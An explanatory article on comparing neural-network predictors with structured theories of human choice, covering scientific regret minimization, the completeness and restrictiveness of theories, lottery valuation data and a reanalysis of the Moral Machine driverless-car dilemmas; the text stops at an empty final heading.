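# Interpreting a Black-Box Predictor by Comparing It with a Theory

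## What is compared with what, and what is the comparison meant to show?

Comparing a black-box predictor with a theory is a research method used mainly in psychology and economics, and increasingly in the natural sciences. A black-box predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that researchers judge by its inputs and outputs because they cannot readily understand its inner workings. A theory here is a structured model whose parts have a stated meaning, such as a utility function or a force law, and which gives a prediction for each input. The network often predicts better than the theory, so researchers compare the two sets of predictions to see where they agree and where they differ.

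Much of the method comes from the study of human decisions. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) named it in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* and tried it on about fifteen million judgments about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) proposed using Centaur, a language model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, as a ready-made predictor, so that researchers need not train a new network for every question. Both papers aim to move from prediction to understanding, but it is not obvious whether that means understanding people, the network's outputs, or the workings of the network.

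### The four quantities

Let x be an input, such as the description of a gamble. The true function f(x) gives the quantity researchers want to know, such as the share of a whole population that would accept the gamble. Researchers observe f only through noisy data, y = f(x) + ε, where ε is the noise. The theory's prediction is g(x), and the trained network's prediction is f̂(x), an estimate of f. This notation follows Agrawal and colleagues.

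The noise can be large. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 gambling problems, with an average of 16 participants per problem. If the true share choosing an option is 30% and 16 people each choose once, the observed share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so observing 20% or 40% would not be surprising.

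A fair comparison gives the theory and the network the same inputs. In the driverless-car study, both received a full description of each dilemma: who stood on either side, which side the car was heading for, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The theory added up a value for each character, subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and turned the difference between the two sides into a probability. It had 22 adjustable numbers, while the network had more than three thousand and far fewer restrictions. For example, the theory had to give a girl the same value on the left as on the right, whereas the network had to learn any such regularity from the data.

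### Training and held-out testing

Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe how a neural network learns to make predictions. The network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The weights usually start as small random numbers. A learning algorithm then measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones (here, the observed shares), calculates how that error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. With enough units, even a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so researchers don't have to guess the form of f in advance.

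The same flexibility lets a model fit the noise along with the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) show that this can happen even in linear regression. With 50 people and 20 unrelated predictors, each correlated only 0.1 with the outcome, the regression will on average appear to explain 45% of the variance. The true figure is 7%, and the fitted equation explains 2% of the variance in new data.

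Researchers guard against this with held-out testing, in which they keep part of the data away from the model during training and score its predictions on that part alone. Agrawal and colleagues fitted every model to 80% of the data, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for five different splits. Their theories predicted better than the network on small datasets, but hardly improved as the data grew, and the network overtook them. It makes sense to treat the network's predictions as a standard for criticising the theory only once the network predicts better than the theory does.

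Even a good score on held-out data holds only for inputs like those the network was trained on (its training distribution). In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) adapted fourteen language models to 10.7 million human choices from 160 experiments. All fourteen beat the best unadapted model in the study when predicting new participants in experiments they had been adapted on, but only three did so on eighteen experiments they had not.

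Good prediction does not make the network understandable either. Anyone with access to the network can print out every weight, but *Artificial cognition* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) points out that for some image classifiers a person could not finish reading the list in fifty years. Reading it would not help much anyway. *A neural network walks into a lab* (Ma and Peters, 2020) contrasts neural networks with traditional models of cognition, which typically have fewer than 20 parameters and consist of simple components such as a decision criterion or a noise level. Modellers know what a decision criterion is before they see any data, but they don't know in advance what an individual weight in a trained network does, because its role depends on thousands or millions of others. This leads to the complaint, which Ma and Peters report, that modelling people with a neural network replaces one black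 box with another.

### A sure 40 or an even chance of 100

Suppose researchers offer people a choice between 40 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the theory that people maximise expected value predicts that they will gamble, but only 30% do. A network that was not trained on this problem predicts 32%.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
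|---|---|---|
| f(x) | Share of the whole population that would gamble | Unknown |
| y | Share observed in the sample | 30% |
| g(x) | Share predicted by expected-value theory | 100% |
| f̂(x) | Share predicted by the network | 32% |

The figures are made up, but real cases are similar. In one problem described in *PsychFM* (2020), 68% of participants preferred the gamble with the lower expected value.

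The raw residual, the difference between data and theory, is 30 − 100 = −70 percentage points. The gap between network and theory is 32 − 100 = −68 points. This gap is also called the smoothed residual, because the network has learned from many problems and its prediction may be less noisy than a single small sample. Expected value still fails here if we allow that people slip and hesitate, which makes a prediction of 100% too extreme. If equal options split the choices evenly and the probability of choosing an option rises with its advantage, then an advantage of 10 puts the gamble above 50%, however erratic people are, and the observed rate is only 30%.

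So the gap suggests that people avoid this gamble for some systematic reason that expected value leaves out. The network arrived at 32% from other problems, which makes it less likely that the observed 30% merely reflects who happened to take part. But the gap does not identify the reason. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) gives choice formulas for two well-known explanations. In expected-utility theory, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp{Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)}, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its subjective value. If u(x) = 0.57√x, so that each extra unit of money matters less than the last, the sure 40 scores 3.61 and the gamble 2.85, and the predicted share of gamblers is 32%. Prospect theory replaces the probability pᵢ with a decision weight π(pᵢ). If value is proportional to money, u(x) = 0.15x, and an even chance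 has a weight of only 0.35, the scores are 6.00 and 5.25, and the predicted share is again 32%. This problem alone therefore can't show whether people avoid the gamble because extra money matters less to them or because they give too little weight to an even chance.

The gap shows that the network's output on this input is close to what people do and far from what expected value predicts. It doesn't show how the network produced that output. The network might carry out the expected-utility calculation, with one internal quantity standing for the value of 40 and another for the value of 100. It would then halve the latter, compare the two and convert the difference into 32%. Or it might have no internal quantity for value, and instead find the three training problems most similar to the new one and average the observed shares. If 34% gambled when the choice was between a sure 35 and an even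 chance of 90, 30% when it was between 45 and 110, and 32% when it was between 40 and 105, the average is 32%.

Multiplying all the amounts in the problem by ten makes the two networks' predictions differ. The network that calculates utilities now predicts that 8% will gamble, while the one that averages still predicts 32%, provided its training included no problems with larger stakes. Researchers call such a problem a diagnostic input. The difference would shrink again if the training problems were more varied. Whether outputs alone can ever establish which process produced them is a formal question with its own literature.

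### What is computed and how

The two imaginary networks illustrate a distinction that Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, drew for any machine that processes information. His example is a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level, which he calls computational theory, concerns what the register computes and why. The register computes addition because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: the order of the goods should not matter, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. These requirements define addition, regardless of how the machine works inside.

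Marr's middle level, representation and algorithm, concerns how the task is done. The register might represent numbers in decimal or binary, and it might add digit by digit and carry. Even with a fixed representation, there are often several algorithms for the same task. The lowest level concerns the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register does with its wires, and Marr mentions a machine built from wooden construction toys that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an answer at one leaves a wide choice at the others.

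When researchers compare g(x) with f̂(x), they compare two mappings from inputs to outputs, which is a comparison of what is computed. Marr also asks why it is computed, and the answer differs for the people and the network. The people stand to win or lose money. The network was trained only to match the observed shares closely, and it gains or loses nothing whether someone receives 40 or 100. Even if its outputs matched expected-utility theory perfectly, it would be a mistake to call the network risk-averse, because at most it would contain a model of risk-averse people.

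A theory can also be right about what is computed but wrong about how. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues this about human thought: rules and symbols may correctly describe the problem that people solve, while people solve it with something more like a neural network, which approximates the rules extremely well without reproducing them exactly. Behaviour can still provide evidence about the algorithm because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under strain. Marr and Tomaso Poggio concluded, primarily from perceptual experiments, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth perception.

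When the machine is a trained network, "how" refers here to the sequence of computations by which the finished network gets from an input to an output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that some earlier writers instead applied Marr's middle level to the learning algorithm that adjusts the weights. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adds that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and physical realisation, so an account of how the network computes its output may well draw on both.

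### Three conclusions

Researchers use these comparisons to support a conclusion about the world, about the network's input-output behaviour, or about its internal process. Each needs more evidence than the one before.

When the conclusion is about the world, the network is used as an instrument. In the lottery example, the conclusion would be that people avoid gambles of this kind in a predictable way that expected value does not capture. Similarly, *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021) concluded from what was then the largest experiment on risky choice that existing theories left room for improvement. Oh and Gobet recommend their own models for the same purpose. The models estimate how much of human behaviour anyone could predict, and hence how complete a theory is, but they "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

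Such a conclusion requires the network to have learned about people in general, but not to resemble a person. Taylor and Taylor warn that a network's parameters reflect what is true in its training data, which need not be true in the world. The network's accuracy is poor evidence that it resembles a person. Yarkoni and Westfall, who want psychologists to care more about prediction, concede that with noisy data a biased and psychologically implausible model can predict better than a truer one. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, adds that several models may predict equally well and suggest conflicting explanations.

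A conclusion about input-output behaviour is a claim about the network itself. One might claim that for all gambles with prizes below 200, its outputs follow expected-utility theory with a square-root value function. This could be true even if the network predicts people badly. Because the claim covers every gamble in that range, a single match at 32% is very weak evidence for it. Such theories can be informative even if nobody examines the network's internals. Ku and colleagues describe a theory that language models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, because they learn by predicting the next word. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

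A conclusion about the internal process would be that the network outputs 32% because it assigns a value to each option and the sure 40 gets the higher value. This claim gives an internal reason, meaning a consideration that is represented inside the system and causes its output. The claim is false of the network that averages similar problems, even though that network also outputs 32%. Storrs and Kriegeskorte caution that a model's success at a task people do well is not strong evidence that it performs similar computations. Finding a quantity inside the network that rises and falls with the value of the options is not enough either. Ku and colleagues stress that such a pattern may play no part in producing the output, and that researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes to find out.

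## How much of the predictable pattern does the theory capture?

Researchers usually summarize a theory's performance on a dataset by its average prediction error, but that number is hard to judge by itself. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compares two tasks to show why. A rule that uses past returns to predict whether a stock will rise or fall is a striking success if it is right 55% of the time. The same accuracy would be very bad for a rule that predicts the Earth's movement, because the masses and positions of the sun and planets almost completely determine where the Earth goes next, whereas past returns are only a small part of what moves a stock price.

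To judge a theory, we therefore need to know the irreducible error, which is the error of the best possible predictor that uses the same inputs. It is above zero whenever the same input can lead to different outcomes. Suppose 30% of people accept a gamble, and a predictor is given only the gamble's description. Its best prediction is 0.3 for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. No theory that uses only the description can lower this error.

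### The completeness formula

Fudenberg and colleagues measure a theory by how much of the achievable improvement it attains, which they call its completeness:

completeness = (naive error − theory error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. A theory scores 0% if it predicts no better than the naive rule and 100% if no other predictor with the same inputs could do better. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022) is a revised version of the work.

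Nobody can observe the best achievable error, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table. The table has one row for each distinct input and predicts the average training response to that input, or the most common response when the task is to predict an action. It imposes no relationship between inputs, so with unlimited data no rule using the same inputs could predict better. Fudenberg and colleagues score both the table and the theories on held-out data.

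In their first application, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries with two outcomes each. For each lottery they stated its certainty equivalent, the sure payment they considered as good as the lottery. The naive rule predicted the lottery's expected value. The main theory was cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory. It gives a prize z the value z^α and gives its probability p the weight

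w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where α, γ and δ are numbers that researchers fit to the data (a fourth covers losses). The fitted values were about 1.02 for α, 0.53 for γ and 0.5 for δ. With these values a 10% chance has a weight of 0.14, an even chance 0.33 and a 90% chance 0.61, so the theory describes people who overrate long shots and underrate good chances.

The second application concerned the first move people make in an unfamiliar game with three possible actions. In the third, people made up strings of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. According to the better of the two theories tested there, by the economists Rabin and Vayanos, people are less likely to choose heads after recent heads.

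| Task | Error measure | Naive rule | Theory | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery | Mean squared error | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move in a game (games with no clearly inferior action) | Share of wrong predictions | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Eighth coin flip | Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Cumulative prospect theory's error of 67.38 means that it typically missed a person's answer by about 8 units of money. Nearly all of this error comes from people giving different answers to the same lottery, since the lookup table did hardly better. Expected-utility theory, with an error of 99.67, was only 11% complete.

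For the coin flips, the theory improved on the naive rule by 0.0008, which is 14% of the table's improvement. It is 0.3% of the distance to perfect prediction, but perfect prediction is impossible when people are imitating a coin. The standard error of each score is about 0.0007, so the 14% is rough.

### Why the benchmark is only a bound

A lookup table needs many responses in each row. If the responses to an input have variance σ², the average of n of them has an expected squared distance of σ²/n from the true mean, so the table's expected error is σ²(1 + 1/n). For the lotteries, n was about 160, so the table overstates the irreducible error by less than 1%.

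The coin-flip data had about as many strings per row, but the same overstatement matters there because the achievable improvement is so small. Correcting for the overstatement, which is about 0.0016, would put the irreducible error near 0.2425 and lower the theory's completeness from 14% to 11%. When Fudenberg and colleagues built the table from only a tenth of the strings, its error was 0.2592, which is worse than guessing one half every time.

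Many datasets, including choices13k, have too few responses per problem for a table, and a table has no row for a problem nobody has answered. Researchers then use a neural network or another flexible learner as the benchmark, because it can pool information from similar problems. But any trained network may have missed some of the predictable pattern, so its error is an upper bound on the best achievable error, and the completeness researchers calculate from it is an upper bound on the theory's true completeness.

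Suppose the naive error is 0.10, the theory's error is 0.06 and the network's is 0.05. The theory's completeness is (0.10 − 0.06) / (0.10 − 0.05) = 80%. If someone then trains a better network with an error of 0.04, the theory's completeness falls to (0.10 − 0.06) / (0.10 − 0.04) = 67%, even though its predictions have not changed. A third network might lower it again. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) studies the gap between the best attainable fit and the fit a trained predictor reaches when forecasting economic variables.

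The score also depends on which naive rule, error measure and set of problems researchers choose. With a cruder naive rule whose error was 0.20, the same theory and the first network would give 0.14 / 0.15 = 93%. The theory of games in the table is 68% complete when researchers count wrong guesses. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang instead scored the probabilities the theory assigns to each action, on a largely overlapping set of games, and found it 44% complete. The choice of problems can matter even more, since the same theory reached 97% on games in which one action had a much higher average payoff than the others.

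### New inputs or a better rule

A theory can predict badly because it lacks a relevant input or because it combines the right inputs wrongly. Completeness helps distinguish these two causes because the benchmark uses the same inputs as the theory.

In the coin-flip example, the theory combines its inputs in the wrong way. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second, cruder lookup table that used only the number of heads among the first seven flips, not their order. This eight-row table attained 59% of the achievable improvement, about four times as much as the theory, which used all seven flips in sequence. A researcher could therefore try to improve the theory by changing how it uses the flips before measuring anything new about the people who wrote them.

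For the lotteries, predictions based only on prizes and probabilities can barely improve, so a better prediction needs another input, such as who is answering or how the lottery is presented. To account for who was answering, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted the other 45 separately for each group. The lookup table's error was 55.45, compared with 65.58 before, although the new test covered fewer people and lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory had an error of 57.14 and was again about 96% complete. It had been nearly complete without the groups too, even though it left out differences between people that accounted for about ten points of error. A theory can therefore score high while leaving out something that matters, because the benchmark may lack the same input.

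*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews the comparisons economists have made since. Existing theories come close to flexible learners in predicting the value of lotteries with two or three outcomes, some choices under risk, and the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They do much worse than the learners when the probabilities are unknown, when predicting how often people choose each action in a new game, and when predicting choices between pairs of lotteries. It is a little surprising that the theories come close on valuing lotteries but not on choosing between them, since the tasks are closely related. Liang considers it an open question whether anything systematic separates the two groups of tasks. She also warns that a learner with more data might still outperform the theories that now look complete.

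### Could the theory have fitted anything?

A theory may be nearly complete because it describes a real regularity, or because it is so flexible that some choice of its parameters would fit almost any data. The lookup table, the extreme case of flexibility, is 100% complete by definition and would have been even if people had valued the lotteries differently.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang proposed a second measure, restrictiveness, to distinguish these explanations. It measures how poorly a theory fits arbitrary synthetic data, and so how much the theory rules out. They applied it to the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved only gains.

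They began by deciding which imaginary valuations to allow. A lottery's value had to lie between its lowest and highest prize. A lottery that was better in some respect (a higher prize or a better chance of the larger one) and worse in none also had to have a higher value. Cumulative prospect theory is already known to imply this second condition, and the authors wanted to find out what else it rules out. A computer then drew a random value for every lottery, discarding any set of values that broke the conditions, and the authors used 1,000 of these sets. For each one they found the parameters that brought the theory as close as possible to the random values, and recorded the squared error that remained. They did the same for the expected-value rule, which has no parameters to adjust. The score is

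restrictiveness = average error of the best-fitting theory / average error of the baseline rule

A score of 0 means the theory can fit every synthetic dataset exactly, and a score of 1 means it fits them no better than the baseline.

Cumulative prospect theory scored 0.28. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of the lottery's certainty equivalent, scored 0.47, so it rules out more. But it was only 27% complete on the real valuations, compared with 95% for cumulative prospect theory.

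Subtracting restrictiveness from 1 makes the two measures easier to compare, because it gives the share of the baseline's error that a theory removes on synthetic data. Cumulative prospect theory removes 95% of the removable error when the valuations come from people, and 72% when they are random except that more money is valued above less. Its 95% is weak support because the theory would have scored well on most other data too. One theory of play in games removes 73% on real data and only 3% on synthetic data, so its fit is much harder to attribute to flexibility. Disappointment aversion removes 27% on the real valuations and 53% on the random ones, which suggests that its flexibility lets it fit patterns that people's valuations don't follow.

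Cumulative prospect theory's close fit to people's valuations still gives it some support, though weak. In *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, Fudenberg and Liang give errors for the same 25 lotteries that put the theory about 3 points above the irreducible error. Its average error on the synthetic valuations was about 64. The errors differ partly because people's valuations are much closer to expected value than random ones are, and expected value is a special case of the theory.

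A theory's restrictiveness also depends on the problems it is applied to. With the same three parameters, cumulative prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.57 on a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 on a set of six-outcome lotteries. A good fit to people's valuations of the six-outcome lotteries would therefore be better evidence for the theory than its fit to the three-outcome ones.

### Which parameters are worth having

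The number of parameters in a theory is a poor measure of its restrictiveness. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested simplified versions of both theories, none with more than three parameters, and the versions' restrictiveness scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.92. A version of cumulative prospect theory with only γ, which controls the curvature of the probability weights, was more complete and more restrictive than a version with α and δ. Adding γ to any version improved its completeness considerably and reduced its restrictiveness only slightly. Adding δ, which raises or lowers all the weights together, reduced restrictiveness considerably for little gain in completeness.

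Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, found the same pattern with different synthetic data. They drew smoothly varying valuations for lotteries across a continuous range of prizes and probabilities. Dropping δ raised the theory's restrictiveness from 0.123 to 0.584 and left its completeness almost unchanged. The full theory's restrictiveness is well below the earlier 0.28, so these scores should be compared only between theories tested on the same synthetic data.

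When one theory is more complete and another more restrictive, the two measures do not settle which is better. Liang explains that a researcher may accept more flexibility because the true pattern is uncertain or varies across settings. She adds that the trade-off still lacks a precise theoretical foundation. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, supply part of one. They show that a version of restrictiveness is equivalent, up to a change of scale, to Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Restrictiveness can therefore help bound how much worse a theory will do on new data than on the data used to fit it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead draws a theory's parameters from a distribution chosen in advance, without fitting them, so the theory cannot adapt to the data used to test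 it.

### Measuring the restrictiveness of a black box

The original measure requires a list or formula for everything a theory could predict, which nobody has for a black-box predictor. Fudenberg, Gao and You avoid this requirement by testing the whole procedure that produces the predictions. They draw a synthetic rule for valuing lotteries, give the procedure a sample of lotteries with the values the rule assigns, and measure its error in predicting the values of new lotteries. They then average this error over many such rules and divide by the baseline's error, which gives a score on the same scale as the original measure.

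They tried this on two procedures that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one, the model wrote a prediction program in a single pass. In the other, it was an agent that could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds before returning a program. On the real valuations, with a pretrained network as the benchmark, the two were almost equally complete, at 98.8% and 98.9%. On synthetic data, with 100 lotteries to learn from, restrictiveness was 0.328 for the single-pass procedure and 0.025 for the agent.

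Much of this difference comes from the programs each procedure chose. For the real data, both procedures always chose formulas that, like cumulative prospect theory, combine a value for each prize with a weight for each probability. For the synthetic data, the single-pass procedure still chose such formulas 92% of the time, while the agent chose them only 10% of the time and otherwise used more flexible methods. Researchers who looked only at the real valuations could not have known that the agent would abandon such formulas when they didn't suit the data.

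The Zurich data are public, so the language model may have seen them in training, which could inflate both completeness figures. A high restrictiveness score is harder to interpret for a procedure than for a theory, because it may mean that the procedure cannot express certain patterns, or only that it failed to find them in the sample it received.

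## How does the gap show where a theory goes wrong?

A completeness score measures how much of the predictable pattern a theory misses, but it doesn't identify the inputs where the theory fails. Ranking inputs by how far the theory's prediction is from the data may not find them, because in a large dataset the largest differences can be mostly noise. In choices13k, the standard error is around 11 percentage points per problem, so even a theory that predicted every true share exactly would typically appear to be off by more than 40 points on at least one problem.

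Agrawal and colleagues therefore rank inputs by the smoothed residual. They call their procedure scientific regret minimization, after a term from machine learning, because it penalises a theory only for errors that it could have avoided. It has six steps:

1. Train a network on the data and check that it predicts held-out data better than the theory.
2. Fit the theory's adjustable numbers to the same data.
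3. Rank the inputs by the size of the smoothed residual.
4. Work out what the inputs at the top have in common, and add a feature to the theory that captures it.
5. Refit the theory and return to step 3, until it predicts about as well as the network.
6. Test any new effect in a fresh experiment.

### When is the network a better guide than the data?

The quantity researchers want is the true residual, f − g, but they can't observe f. The raw residual is y − g = (f − g) + ε. If the noise ε averages zero whatever the input and has variance σ², squaring and averaging gives

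E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

because the cross term 2ε(f − g) averages zero. The smoothed residual is f̂ − g = (f − g) + (f̂ − f), and the same steps give

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

Here the cross term stays, because the network's errors may be related to the theory's. Agrawal and colleagues prefer the smoothed residual when its average square is the smaller of the two, which means

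2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ²

They state that the smoothed residuals then correlate better with the true residuals than the raw ones do. They expect the condition to hold once the dataset is large enough, because a network's error shrinks with more training data.

The condition doesn't guarantee this. If the network has learned exactly what the theory predicts, then f̂ = g and the left side becomes −2E[(f − g)²] + E[(f − g)²] = −E[(f − g)²]. This is never positive, so the condition holds however bad the theory is. But f̂ − g is zero for every input, so the ranking in step 3 contains no information, and the method can't detect errors that the network and the theory share.

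The condition compares the average sizes of the two residuals, but a residual can be small because it omits the errors researchers are looking for. A more useful comparison is how far each residual is from the true one. The raw residual is off by ε and the smoothed residual by f̂ − f, so the smoothed one is closer on average when E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ². In a simulation consistent with this second condition, Agrawal and colleagues generated noisy data from a known polynomial, fitted a simple linear model as the theory, and trained a network on the same data. The smoothed residuals tracked the theory's true errors better than the raw ones did once the network's error fell below the noise. The second condition is still only about averages, so particular errors can stay hidden even when it holds.

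With real data nobody knows f, so researchers can't check either condition. Agrawal and colleagues instead relied on the network once it predicted better than the theory. This rules out f̂ = g, since the two would then predict equally well, but the network can still share the theory's errors on some inputs. Suppose 30% of people would accept a gamble, the theory predicts 60%, and the network, which has seen few similar problems, predicts 58%. The theory is wrong by 30 points, but the smoothed residual is only 2 points, so the problem ends up far down the list. The gap misses errors that the network shares with the theory, and it also appears where the theory is right and the network is wrong, so Oh and Gobet's description of it as identifying precisely where a theory can improve is too strong.

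### The Moral Machine study

The driverless-car judgments come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about forty million decisions from people in over two hundred countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory, which assigned values to characters and penalties for swerving and crossing illegally, predicted 75.6% of held-out judgments correctly, compared with 76.8% for the network.

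The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to hit the humans, while the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers then looked at 44 similar dilemmas, in which the car was heading for the same kinds of people and an equal number of cats and dogs stood on the other side. Between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to hit the humans in these, so the theory was probably right about the first dilemma too. Agrawal and colleagues call the data for that dilemma noisy, but a fault in the data is more likely, because chance alone would almost never produce 99% among 649 people if the true rate were about 17%. Checking similar dilemmas matters because a network can also smooth away a genuine exception.

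The five largest smoothed residuals all came from dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In the first, 30.1% of participants chose to hit the human, while the network predicted 27.2% and the theory predicted 69.9%. The theory was wrong because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of the crossing signal and the car's direction. Further down the list they found dilemmas between old and young people, and they added a preference for the young.

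| Stage | What the researchers added | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting theory | – | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1 | Six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2 | Further contrasts, such as doctors against other humans | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3 | Pairings of a contrast with the signal or the car's direction | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Round 4 | Combinations of all three | 0.768 | 0.830 |
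| Network | – | 0.768 | 0.833 |

AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The researchers stopped when the theory's scores were as close as possible to the network's. A lookup table of the observed shares reached an AUC of 0.804, but that figure is too optimistic because the researchers scored the table on the same data they had used to build it. Some of the remaining difference may be predictable, but further rounds of comparison wouldn't reveal any part that the theory and the network miss in the same way.

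Smoothed residuals became more useful relative to raw residuals as the theory improved. In the first round, the network's predictions were fairly close to the data on three of the five largest raw residuals, so either list would have pointed to real errors in the theory. By the fourth round, the network's prediction was within 9 points of the theory's on all five of the largest raw residuals, which suggests that little was left to learn from them. On the five largest smoothed residuals, the network's prediction was within 4 points of the data and at least 24 points from the theory's.

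### Who decides what the residuals have in common?

The network helps rank the dilemmas, but people have to decide what the top-ranked ones have in common. In the first round, the researchers identified two contrasts from the residuals, humans against animals and old against young. They added four more (fat against fit, more against fewer, male against female, and high against low status) because the designers of the Moral Machine had built the dilemmas around all six.

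Other researchers might have fixed the same errors by dropping the penalty for illegal crossing whenever an animal was on the other side, instead of adding a general preference for humans. Either change would reduce the largest residuals. Choosing between them requires dilemmas where their predictions differ, such as those with no crossing signal, where only the general preference for humans would change the theory's predictions. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that the basic form of their theory, in which values and penalties add up, may be wrong.

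They still see the human step as an advantage because researchers can connect a new feature with earlier work and reject one that reflects a quirk of the dataset. They compared their result with an automatic method that started from all pairs and triples of the basic inputs and repeatedly dropped those whose weights might be zero. After fourteen rounds, the automatic method had 181 features and an accuracy of 0.758, slightly below the accuracy they had reached in their own first round. The contrast between humans and animals depends on all twenty character types at once, so a method limited to triples can't represent it.

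The final theory has more than 200 weights, compared with 22 at the start. Each has a plain label, but reading one on its own can be misleading. For example, the theory strongly favours a man over a dog because a separate preference for humans over animals has a weight of 1.034. The individual weights for the man and the dog are almost equal, at 0.339 and 0.333.

### What does a fresh experiment add?

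Anyone who searches thousands of dilemmas for striking patterns will find some that are due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three of their findings on new participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The plan called for 1,956 participants after exclusions.

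In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a human and saving a dog. The researchers predicted that people would save a criminal less often than a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. All 18 comparisons supported this, with differences of 9 to 24 percentage points.

The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, people were less willing to save a child who crossed illegally with an adult than one who crossed illegally alone, perhaps because they hold adults more responsible than children for breaking the law. New participants chose either between saving a child and saving an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. The researchers predicted that adding the adults would change people's choices in the four comparisons where the child's side was crossing illegally, but not in the other eight.

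Two of these twelve predictions failed. Adding the adults made no significant difference for a girl crossing illegally in front of the car (p = 0.152), but did for a boy crossing legally in front of the car (p = 0.013). The boy's result may be a false alarm, since eight independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. A more serious problem is that the preprint's results table shows people saving the child's side more often when an adult was there, which contradicts both the text and the original data. The column headings may be swapped, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

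The third experiment used dilemmas between a man and a woman or between a large person and an athlete. In the original data, people tended to favour the woman and the athlete. The researchers predicted that when there was no crossing signal, people would treat a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but would give a woman or an athlete the benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions held. With no signal, participants saved the man or the large person at a rate 8 to 12 points below the midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. The rates for the woman and the athlete did not differ significantly from the midpoint.

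The effects were also smaller in the new data. The disadvantage for criminals was 22 to 35 points in the Moral Machine data and 16 to 20 points in the third experiment. Findings that researchers select for their size often shrink when retested, although the participants and procedure also differed here. In the second experiment, the four differences the researchers had predicted were about half their original size. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect effects of the original size, which may explain why they did not detect the one for the girl.

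A new experiment can confirm that people save criminals less often than other humans, but it can't show why. Agrawal and colleagues call the effect criminal dehumanization because the theory predicted better when its preference for humans over animals no longer applied to criminals. They considered whether participants wanted to punish criminals or thought that saving them would do less good, and argued that the theory's low value for a criminal already accounts for both. That argument depends on the theory separating these motives correctly, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers also made the new dilemmas with the Moral Machine's design tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects occur outside that kind of task.

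### Board positions that occur only once

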